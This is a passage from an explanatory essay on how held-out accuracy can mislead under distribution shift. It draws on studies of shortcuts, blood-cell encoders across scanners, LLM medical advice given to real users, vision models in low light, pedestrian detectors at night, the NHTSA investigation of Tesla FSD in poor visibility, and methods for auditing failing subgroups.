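s = y + αη

which is the answer itself blurred by further noise. η has variance 1, and α depends on the setting. If α is 0.5 in the training data, the best prediction is 0.2x + 0.8s, and the error falls to 0.2. If α is 2 in the new setting, the same prediction has an error of 2.6. Adding s improved the held-out score by a factor of five and made the model worse than before in the new setting.

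When the data contain subgroups, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can be curved instead. Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets with a majority and a minority group, such as cats photographed indoors and cats photographed outdoors. In a typical case, the majority made up 90% of the familiar data and half of the new data. If a change to the model raises accuracy by one point on the majority and lowers it by three on the minority, overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points on the familiar data (0.9 − 0.3) and falls by one point on the new data (0.5 − 1.5). With these proportions, the two accuracies move in opposite directions whenever the minority loses between one and nine points for each point the majority gains.

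When Liang and colleagues plotted the two groups' accuracies against each other, the points formed a crescent, which they call a "moon shape". On the probit scale, the crescent became the familiar straight line in datasets without a shortcut but stayed curved in datasets with one. In part of the range in those curved cases, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. To test the cause, the researchers strengthened the shortcut in one dataset while keeping the number of images and the size of each group fixed, and the curve became more pronounced. These results partly support both sides, because the line is a good description when a dataset has no shortcut, but a team can't tell from a held-out score whether its dataset has one.

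Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar and new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports results from more than 400 networks trained to classify satellite images in which the region was a shortcut. With clean labels, accuracy on familiar and new images rose together. When each training label had a 0.5 probability of being corrupted, networks that had memorised every label showed the reverse, with higher accuracy on familiar images accompanying lower accuracy on new ones. Among networks that had not fully memorised the labels, the relation stayed positive but was weaker.

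Sanyal and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model memorises a wrong label by using some detail that singles out that example but is irrelevant to the task. Each detail has little effect on familiar data, but if a new setting changes many of them unfavourably, their effects add up. The experiment's corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it often does. Sanyal and colleagues needed both wrong labels and a shortcut to reverse the line, whereas Teney and colleagues saw reversals without adding any wrong labels.

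It is not known how common inverse relations are. Teney and colleagues found them to varying extents in four of five further datasets, but they cite a large earlier study that found none. They suggest that the size of the shift matters. When the new test is a careful rebuild of the old one, accuracy on familiar data is a good guide. As the new setting becomes less similar, they say, more features turn into shortcuts and the relation weakens or reverses, and in extreme cases no model does well. They call this ordering informal, and a team can't use it to predict how large a shift its own model will face.

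### Fifteen encoders and four sets of blood cells

Most of these studies cover models with a wide range of scores. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) considers a buyer who must choose among models that all score around 99%.

The researchers tested 15 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Some had been trained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and others on general photographs. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on its numbers to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training images came from Acevedo, a collection of 10,298 cells from one type of scanner. They then applied the classifiers, without adjustment, to three other collections, including Raabin, whose pictures were taken with a smartphone through a microscope.

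The table shows macro-F1 scores for seven of the encoders. The F1 score for a cell type combines the share of cells of that type that the model finds with the share of cells it labels as that type that are correct. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five types.

| Encoder | Learned from | Acevedo, held out | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin | Rank on MLL23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
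| RedDino | Mainly red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 | 1 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 | 2 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Images with captions | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.290 | 8 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 | 10 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 | 14 |
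| CLIP-B/16 | Images with captions | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 | 15 |

All 15 models scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out Acevedo cells. Sharma and Tapadiva report a drop of 34% to 72% on the other collections, though their individual scores give a slightly wider range, 29% to 75%. DinoBloom-L, the best on Acevedo, came 10th on MLL23. A hospital with MLL23's scanner that had chosen DinoBloom-L for its held-out score would have had a macro-F1 15 points lower than with RedDino. On Matek, DinoBloom-L was still the best, so choosing by held-out score would have picked the right model there.

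The models' confidence scores also did not reveal the failures. Sharma and Tapadiva grouped predictions by confidence, measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and averaged the gaps. This calibration error was 0.004 on Acevedo and 0.35 on the other collections, mostly because of overconfidence. A model with 90% confidence in every prediction and 55% accuracy would have an error of 0.35.

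The usual remedy is to divide a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature fitted on Acevedo barely helped, leaving the error at 0.32, because the model was already well calibrated there. One fitted on only 32 labelled cells from the new scanner reduced the error to about 0.09. But changing the temperature doesn't change which answer the model ranks first, so the hospital would still get the same wrong diagnoses, though with more accurate confidence figures.

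Testing a model on altered training images can miss such failures. Laboratories stain blood cells before photographing them, and stains differ in colour, so Sharma and Tapadiva simulated stain changes. DinoBloom performed well on these but badly on the real images from MLL23. The largest measurable change on MLL23 was a shift in the average values of the encoders' outputs. With DinoBloom-B, a sister model, the classifier labelled 57% of MLL23's lymphocytes as neutrophils and got only 16% right, while with DINOv2-B it identified 82% correctly. Taori and colleagues found that in photographs, too, robustness to synthetic corruptions poorly predicted robustness to natural changes.

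The exact ranks are only a rough guide. The rank correlation between Acevedo and MLL23 scores was 0.27, but with only 15 encoders the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. When the researchers used each of the four collections in turn for training, the median correlation over 12 pairs was 0.45, and in 8 of them the encoder that scored best within the training collection did not score best on the other collection. The ranks also depend on the classifier. With one that copies the label of the most similar training cell, the median correlation was 0.65, but scores within the training collection were lower.

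DinoBloom was at a disadvantage too, because all the encoders received images of 224 × 224 pixels and it does better with larger ones. At 518 × 518, DinoBloom-L would have ranked in the middle, still behind RedDino and a smaller DinoBloom. Some collections also lacked patient records, so the researchers split Acevedo by image. Cells from the same patient may therefore be on both sides of the split, which would make the held-out scores too high. This weakens the experiment as a measure of pure scanner effects, but many published 99% scores may have the same flaw.

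A hospital might want to pick the best encoder using its own unlabelled images. One statistic, which favours encoders whose predictions are spread evenly over the five cell types, seemed to do this perfectly on a test with equal numbers of each type. But real blood is mostly neutrophils, with very few basophils, so a good encoder's predictions should be uneven too. On a realistic mix from MLL23, the encoder selected by the statistic scored 0.29 below the best one, while the encoder selected by held-out score was 0.15 below. This problem could not be seen on the balanced test. Methods based on agreement between models also beat the held-out score on balanced data, but Sharma and Tapadiva did not test them on realistic mixes.

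### Whether broader training data close the gap

If shortcuts come from narrow data, the natural remedy is to train on more varied data. Simply adding more data would help less, since new photographs of cows would mostly show grass too. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding data from the same source always raised accuracy in the familiar setting. But when some labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy in the new setting, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

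The best-known example of robustness from broad data is CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. Teney and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues, who concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from the content of its training data, not the amount. The satellite-image classifier that did best on later pictures of Africa also started from a network trained on image-caption pairs.

Kaplun and colleagues compared networks pretrained on another large image collection with networks of the same design and overall accuracy that were trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had far fewer images on which answers got worse as overall accuracy improved. This difference, which favoured broader training, could not be seen from overall accuracy alone.

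Salaudeen and colleagues tested CLIP-style models, without training them on the datasets, on the same subsets where their own models had shown an inverse relation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the subset. For the CLIP-style models, the two accuracies rose together, with correlations of 0.62 or more for all five image tasks. They warn against calling this robustness. Both sets of images may have been new to these models, in which case the result is not evidence about moving from familiar data to new data. Or both may have been among the models' training images, since many of the datasets are public. The subsets were also built from the weaknesses of other models, and a search aimed at CLIP-style models might find different subsets.

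Any test of a model trained on much of the web may include images the model saw in training. Outsiders can't check for this overlap if the developer doesn't publish the training data.

The blood-cell study shows how hard overlap is to interpret even when it is known. DinoBloom had been trained on all three of the collections on which its scores fell, although without the new classifier's labels. It had not been trained on the fourth, Acevedo, yet it did best of all when the researchers trained the classifier on the other three and tested it there. So there is no clear sign that overlap inflated DinoBloom's scores, but Acevedo's images are also easier, and four collections are not enough to separate the two explanations. The two CLIP encoders, trained on varied web images, came 8th and 15th on MLL23, so that training was evidently not a good substitute for training on blood-cell images from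 different scanners.

More relevant variety in the training data did help. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a general encoder further on labelled cells from one additional scanner, then tested it as before.

| Further training on | Gain on Matek | Gain on MLL23 | Gain on Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| MLL23 | 0.278 | 0.246 | 0.198 |
| Raabin | 0.101 | 0.061 | 0.321 |

Every entry is positive, so adding data from a second scanner improved performance even on scanners the encoder had not yet seen. On average, the gain was larger on the scanner that supplied the extra data. Part of the gain must come from learning more about white blood cells in general, since the encoder had never had labels for them before. The results support collecting data from several scanners, but they don't show that the encoder will work well on the next one.

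### When the new condition is a person

Language models are trained on so much text that a new medical question is unlikely to involve a disease missing from their training data. But their tests can still leave out an important operating condition, the people who use them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

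Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised them. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

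| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The gap between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that names more has more chances to be right.

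The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something important. Many participants then failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model had made. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

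Neither of two common tests would have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. Simulated users, like simulated stains, vary only in the ways their designers thought to include.

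The study used models from 2024, which are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether people who use them will also do better or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results will grow.

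## What happens when the light changes

Light should be one of the easier conditions to test. Anyone can photograph a street again after sunset, whereas a hospital can't easily recreate the ways its patients describe a headache. But teams often leave light unchecked because few datasets record it.

### What light does to an image

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, simulate what happens as the light fades. They lower the exposure by a number of stops, ΔEV, each of which halves the light. Image files store brightness on a compressed scale, so a stored value x becomes

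x′ = 2^(−ΔEV/2.2) × x

The table shows this formula's results for two shades of grey, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), at the study's five levels of darkness.

| Level | Stops | Light left | Shade that was 200 | Shade that was 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 107 | 96 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 57 | 51 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/64 | 30 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 19 | 17 |
| 5 | 9 | 1/512 | 12 | 11 |

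At level 5, a grey coat that stood out against a lighter wall differs from it by a single step, which noise can easily hide. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects λ of them on average, the count varies by about √λ. For a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, that is 1% of the signal. With 1/181 of the light, the pixel collects about 55 photons and the variation is about 13%. The camera's electronics add more noise, some of it as visible bands in the picture. Brightening the picture afterwards also brightens the noise.

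Glare causes the opposite problem by pushing pixels to 255, which erases the detail behind it. Shadows create edges that aren't part of any object, street lamps tint everything they light, and the infrared cameras that photograph wildlife at night don't record the colours people see by day.

"Bad light" covers several conditions, and a fix that helps models in one can hurt them in another. Park and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on noisy images. Brightening the images with software improved the models' performance at the two darkest levels but worsened it at the three milder ones.

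### Why datasets seldom record it

People who label images usually mark what is in them and leave out the lighting. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) presents a model that describes scenes for people with low vision and ranks the objects by importance. To test it in dim light, the researchers had to pick 50 dark images from each dataset by hand. On one dataset, the score for the wording of the captions held up, but a score for the ranking fell from 0.60 to 0.53. Fifty images are too few to measure such a drop precisely, and a different person might have picked different ones.

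Where labels for light and weather exist, they can be coarse or incomplete. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, sorted 5,933 street images by conditions to test pedestrian detectors. One of their sources, the American driving collection BDD100k, came with labels for time of day, but "day" included dawn and dusk. The researchers had to label the images for rain themselves. They judged 277 images rainy and 3,800 not rainy, and couldn't tell for the other 1,856. There were too few images of fog or snow to analyse.

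Counting dusk as day can hide a model's weakness at dusk. *VLAN* (2026) reports how often vision-language models succeed at a navigation task under different lighting. Of six open models, four did slightly better at night than by day, and four had their lowest score at dusk. The model with the highest daytime score succeeded 43.3% of the time by day, 42.0% at night and 36.8% at dusk. A team that compared only its day and night scores would have concluded that lighting made almost no difference.

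### Changing one thing at a time

Night streets differ from day streets in traffic and the number of people, as well as in light. To separate the effect of light, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered images from 3D models of objects in 11 categories, lighting each scene with one to four lamps. Ten numbers described the camera, and eleven described each lamp's position, direction, size and colour. The researchers drew these numbers at random from fixed ranges to make about half a million training images, so that the training data had no gap in lighting. They drew the test images from the same ranges.

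They then took images that a network had classified correctly and used a search program to vary the light a little, always within the training range, until the network made a mistake or the search ended without finding one. They did the same with the camera. The "change" columns in the table show how much the search had to change the light or camera on average, as a percentage of the full range.

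| Network | Test accuracy | Light: errors found | Light: change | Camera: errors found | Camera: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 42% | 6.5% | 71% | 1.8% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 36% | 5.4% | 58% | 1.8% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 40% | 7.0% | 45% | 2.3% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 25% | 6.7% | 53% | 2.2% |
| ViT | 58% | 65% | 4.6% | 85% | 1.3% |
| DeIT | 63% | 51% | 4.5% | 85% | 1.3% |
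| DeIT, distilled | 64% | 55% | 4.5% | 86% | 1.2% |

For ResNet18, small changes in lighting turned 42% of the correct answers into errors. The program searched for the worst case, so this figure is not the share of small changes that cause errors. ResNet18 and the other networks tested also made many errors on ordinary test images, which makes it less surprising that the search found more after small changes in lighting. The more accurate networks were generally more robust to these changes, which fits the view that accuracy brings robustness.

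Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera and lighting settings of the misclassified images and found no region where the networks were especially weak. Full coverage of the lighting range had not made the networks reliable at every point within it. A team that split this test into bright and dim images would probably have found similar accuracy in both and missed the problem.

None of these image networks came near 99%. Madan and colleagues trained networks that did on a much simpler task, sorting lists of numbers into two classes. Networks with over 99% accuracy on held-out data still had an error close to practically every point they got right, unless the training set was very large. For lists of 20 numbers, 100,000 examples could be enough to prevent this, but the result depended on the random starting weights. When the researchers retrained one robust network from different starting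 weights, their search for nearby errors succeeded 99% of the time. For lists of 500 numbers, 10 million examples were not enough. A network can therefore score above 99% and still make errors very close to the test cases, though we can't tell from this experiment how common that is among accurate image classifiers.

Other researchers have varied the light using a real camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures, taken with the lights on or off and with different camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) lists those settings, and the slowest shutter with the widest aperture lets in about 2,560 times as much light as the fastest with the narrowest. The camera photographed the pictures on a monitor, which gives off its own light. A later version uses printed pictures and six kinds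 of lighting, which is closer to how light falls on real objects. Training on such variations made models more robust, even on older benchmarks.

### Weather and infrared

Weather changes the light, among other things. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) searched the internet for photographs of ten kinds of object in which only one factor was unfamiliar, such as the object's shape, its background or the weather. ResNet-50 lost 16.0 percentage points of accuracy in unfamiliar weather, the largest drop for any factor, compared with 6.5 against an unfamiliar background.

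The order changed when the team collected more images. In the larger dataset that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *OOD-CV-v2*, the same kind of network's score fell 12.4 points in unfamiliar weather, from 83.9% to 71.5%. An unfamiliar background now lowered the score by 18.8 points, and of the six factors only an unfamiliar viewing angle did less harm than weather. Weather mattered in both versions, but a team shouldn't use either of them to decide which condition is the most dangerous.

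Combinations were worse than the separate drops suggest. Weather and an unfamiliar viewing angle together caused a drop of 32.5 points, to 51.4%, while their separate drops add up to about 20 points, 7.8 of them from the angle. A detector that passes one test in the rain and another on unusual poses could still fail on a cyclist bending over in the rain.

The wildlife photographs that Salaudeen and colleagues studied are a less clear example. Their models learned from automatic cameras at three locations and then classified animals at a fourth. Their search picked out a subset of about 1,000 of the new photographs on which models that were more accurate at the familiar locations tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.77. The examples they show from this subset include infrared shots and bobcats partly hidden from view, while those from outside it show bobcats in daylight in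 the middle of the frame, much like the training images.

This suggests that the more accurate models had come to depend on daylight views. But the researchers show only a few examples, and a hidden animal is hard to recognise in any light. They also had AI models describe what set the subset apart. The descriptions included "reflections or glare" along with frost and motion blur, but the researchers found this method inconsistent. Labels for infrared and daylight would have let them count how many of the 1,000 photographs were taken at night.

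### Recent models in the dark

Park and colleagues tested vision-language models, which were trained on far more varied images than these classifiers. The test had about 9,400 questions on 52 indoor scenes, such as what kind of room it is or what colour an object is. Every model still became less accurate as the images got darker, and sensor noise made the drop steeper. At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did without seeing any image.

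One model's failures in the dark could look like confident answers. At the darkest level, it called 88% of objects black, although only 15% were, and 67% of rooms living rooms, although only 32% were. When the researchers asked about objects that were present, it missed 89% of them. It reported objects that weren't there only 5% of the time, so a test that counted only false alarms would have made it look excellent.

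The researchers also compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with people on open-ended questions about the same kind of scene.

| | Original light | 1/16 of the light | 1/181 of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| People | 85.1% | 74.2% | 50.7% |

GPT-4o did better than people in the dark, though worse in good light. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage in the dark, because people saw darkened images on a screen, and their eyes would have adapted in a real dark room. Still, the model's score fell only about eight points when more than 99% of the light was removed, so darkness doesn't always ruin performance.

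In near-darkness, the right answer may be unclear. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered outdoor scenes in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at midnight, and asked 18 models whether a person was visible. At midnight, a scene can contain a person whom no viewer can see. The researchers therefore had people judge 2,000 images and trained a classifier to extend these judgements to the rest of the night images. This is a fair way to compare a model with human sight, but it could be misleading for a car, because a pedestrian nobody can see in the image is still on the road.

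Their results also show how high accuracy can hide a weakness. With the person 5.4 metres away, a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, was right 94.7% of the time, more often than any other model. But its macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no", was only 50.4 out of 100. If 95% of the images showed a visible person, a model that always answered "yes" would be 95% accurate and have a macro-F1 of about 49. So Gemma may have done little better than a model that ignored the image. Gemma's scores are averages over the four times of day, so they don't isolate the effect of darkness.

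A third benchmark, *EgoNight* (2026), matches day and night more closely. Its 3,658 questions are about first-person videos, filmed or rendered, that show the same scenes and actions by day and by night. Leading models did clearly worse at night. Newer models may do better, but developers can't assume from these studies that broad training has solved the problem.

### Pedestrians by day and by night

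Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on real street images from four datasets. They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find. The first four detectors in the table also find other objects, and the last four are specialised for pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed, day | Adults missed, night | Children missed, day | Children missed, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
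| YOLOX | 10.8% | 17.8% | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| RetinaNet | 12.7% | 19.0% | 41.9% | 62.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25.6% | 33.8% |
| ALFNet | 26.5% | 65.1% | 49.4% | 83.1% |
| CSP | 28.6% | 63.4% | 46.9% | 76.1% |
| MGAN | 27.9% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
| PRNet | 34.8% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 93.0% |
| Average | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

Every detector missed more adults and more children at night. The average miss rate for adults doubled to 37.7%, close to the 40% night error rate of the invented detector at the start. The real detectors were far worse than the invented one by day, however.

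The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of detector. At night, the general detectors missed about 13% of adults and the specialised ones about 63%. This may be because CityPersons, the usual benchmark for pedestrian detection, contains only daytime images, so tuning a specialised detector on it would not reveal a weakness at night. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

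Most of the night images came from different cities than many of the day images, so light may not account for the whole increase. But within BDD100k alone, the average miss rate for light-skinned pedestrians still rose from 27.3% by day to 47.2% at night. The study may also understate the problem, because it included only pedestrians whom human labellers could see well enough to describe.

Darkness affected some groups more than others. By day, detectors missed men and women about equally often. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. The gap in miss rates between children and adults grew from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night. The night figures for children are rough because the main night dataset includes only 68 children. For one detector with a miss rate of 63%, the uncertainty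 is about eleven points either way.

The average gap between skin tones grew from 0.15 points by day to 3.16 at night, but it was not statistically significant at either time. The detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, the opposite of the gap in *Gender Shades*. The night miss rates for dark-skinned pedestrians are all consistent with a group of 119 people. With a group that small, a detector with average miss rates would need a gap of about ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The study therefore neither shows that darkness creates a skin-tone gap nor rules out a moderate one in either direction.

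### Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented road case involves Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

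In March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counted nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also showed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

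The warning software is an example of the monitor that safety engineers want. It must assess whether the camera images are good enough using only those same images, which is hard. A late warning is little better than none, because a driver warned just before impact has no time to take over.

Tesla began working on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

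In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information, according to *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* on the electric-car news site Electrek. The investigation by then covered about 3.2 million cars. The regulator asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and asked why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024. Electrek infers from the document's title that Tesla knew cameras alone were less safe, but the contents are not public. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had earlier told the site's editor that ordinary radar made the system less safe because it added more noise than information.

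This evidence is about a deployed system rather than a published test score, and neither NHTSA document contains an accuracy figure to check against the crashes. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars had driven in glare, fog and dust, and judging that rate would require knowing how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labels kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, and NHTSA thinks some may have gone unreported. The researchers who picked out dark images by hand had a similar problem. They could look through a whole dataset, but a company with millions of cars can't watch every drive.

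Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July request. An Engineering Analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, and opening one does not mean the regulator has found a defect.

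## Whether failing subgroups can be found in data already collected

Tesla told NHTSA that its labels were too limited to find every crash in poor visibility. When a team's labels do record the conditions, it can check for failing subgroups with a simple audit:

1. Label each test example for a property, such as day or night.
2. Compute the model's accuracy on each subgroup.
3. Put a confidence interval around each figure.
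4. Report the lowest figure alongside the average.

### Auditing by label

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this for a model that checks chest X-rays for an enlarged heart. The table shows some of their subgroups.

| Subgroup | X-rays | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,281 | 87% | ± 1 point |
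| Men | 13,134 | 88% | ± 1 point |
| Women | 9,127 | 87% | ± 1 point |
| Aged 60 or under | 10,032 | 91% | ± 1 point |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 84% | ± 1 point |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 83% | ± 2 points |
| Morbidly obese patients | 711 | 81% | ± 3 points |
| Patients with fluid in the lungs | 5,454 | 80% | ± 1 point |

Some of these differences come from how common the condition is. The model correctly clears 94% of X-rays without an enlarged heart but finds only 47% of those with one. Across the subgroups in the audit, between 10% and 24% of X-rays show the condition. If the model had the same two success rates in every subgroup, its accuracy would still fall from about 89% where the condition is least common to about 83% where it is most common. Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean that the model misses more cases. It found 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients, well above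 its average, although its accuracy for them was below average.

In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present free software for such audits. It also scores subgroups defined by a combination of properties, such as young women. In their test on skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUC did not. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in how common cancer was in each subgroup.

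The audit can only check properties that somebody has labelled, which is its main weakness. The detector for collapsed lungs would have passed an audit by age and sex, because its dataset had no label for chest drains. For medical devices, even basic patient characteristics often go unreported. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% reported patients' race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported age subgroups.

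### Why searching many subgroups gives false alarms

A team could label its data with every property it can think of. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 40 subgroups defined by one property, 760 defined by two and 9,120 defined by three. Even if the model's errors had nothing to do with any of the properties, testing all 9,920 subgroups at the usual 5% level could flag about 500 of them.

The worst subgroup score can also be low by chance alone. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 99% on each of 100 separate subgroups, and the test has 50 cases from each. There is about a 75% chance that the model makes three or more errors on at least one subgroup, which would put its measured accuracy there at 94% or less.

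*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows this with a real language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a benchmark of questions about documents. Of the 34 question properties examined, 20 were associated with error-rate differences of at least ten percentage points, but only one of those 20 passed an ordinary significance test. The error rate was 36 points lower on examples with many named entities, such as people and places, but the difference shrank to 5 points on held-out examples.

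Statisticians have two main remedies. One is to search for subgroups in one part of the data and test them in another, as Repantis and colleagues did. The other is to set a stricter threshold when there are more tests. Dividing the 5% equally among the subgroups, as before, makes real failures hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups reported. It ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

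p_(r) ≤ q × r / L

and reports the first r subgroups, where q is the share of false alarms the team will accept. None of the 34 properties passed this test. Subgroups usually overlap, which can invalidate such procedures, but *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that this one still works in large samples when each answer is simply right or wrong.

Avoiding false alarms means missing some real failures. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with one true failing subgroup, using the sizes of their own tests (115 to 160 questions). When the subgroup's error rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of other questions, their method found the subgroup less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for the method to find the subgroup 80% of the time. An audit that small can find no failing subgroups even when the model has a serious weakness.

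### Grouping images without labels

Automatic discovery tries to do without the labels. The best-known method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** An encoder such as CLIP gives images with similar content similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP does the same for text.
2. **Group.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups by their embeddings, their right answers and the classifier's predictions.
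3. **Describe.** The program subtracts the average embedding of the group's main class from that of the group, then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches what is left.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Its settings are chosen to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ given Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ given Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ given Sⱼ)^γ

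where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its right answer, ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction and Sⱼ the j-th group. The sum is high when the images in a group look alike, have the same right answer and get the same prediction. A larger γ gives more weight to the answers and less to appearance. One group for a pedestrian detector might be dark street scenes in which there is a pedestrian and the detector reported none.

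Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a model and at least one known subgroup on which it did badly, because the subgroup was rare, had many wrong labels or lacked a shortcut the model relied on. Domino identified the subgroup in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the subgroup correctly 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the kind of failure. Domino had no advantage on photographs when the cause was a shortcut, and sorting those images by right answer and prediction worked better than its mixture model.

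Even the best method of 2022 missed most of the failures its developers had planted. The developers warned that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

### Can people tell what a group has in common?

A group of images is of little use until somebody can tell from it what is wrong with the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people can do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and picked five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. For each kind, they took four groups of images from Domino, four from another method called PlaneSpot and four of randomly chosen errors, for 60 groups in all.

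Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images, 20 images at a time, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they described the kind of image they thought the network did badly on. The researchers then searched the dataset for more images that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and found enough for 136. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

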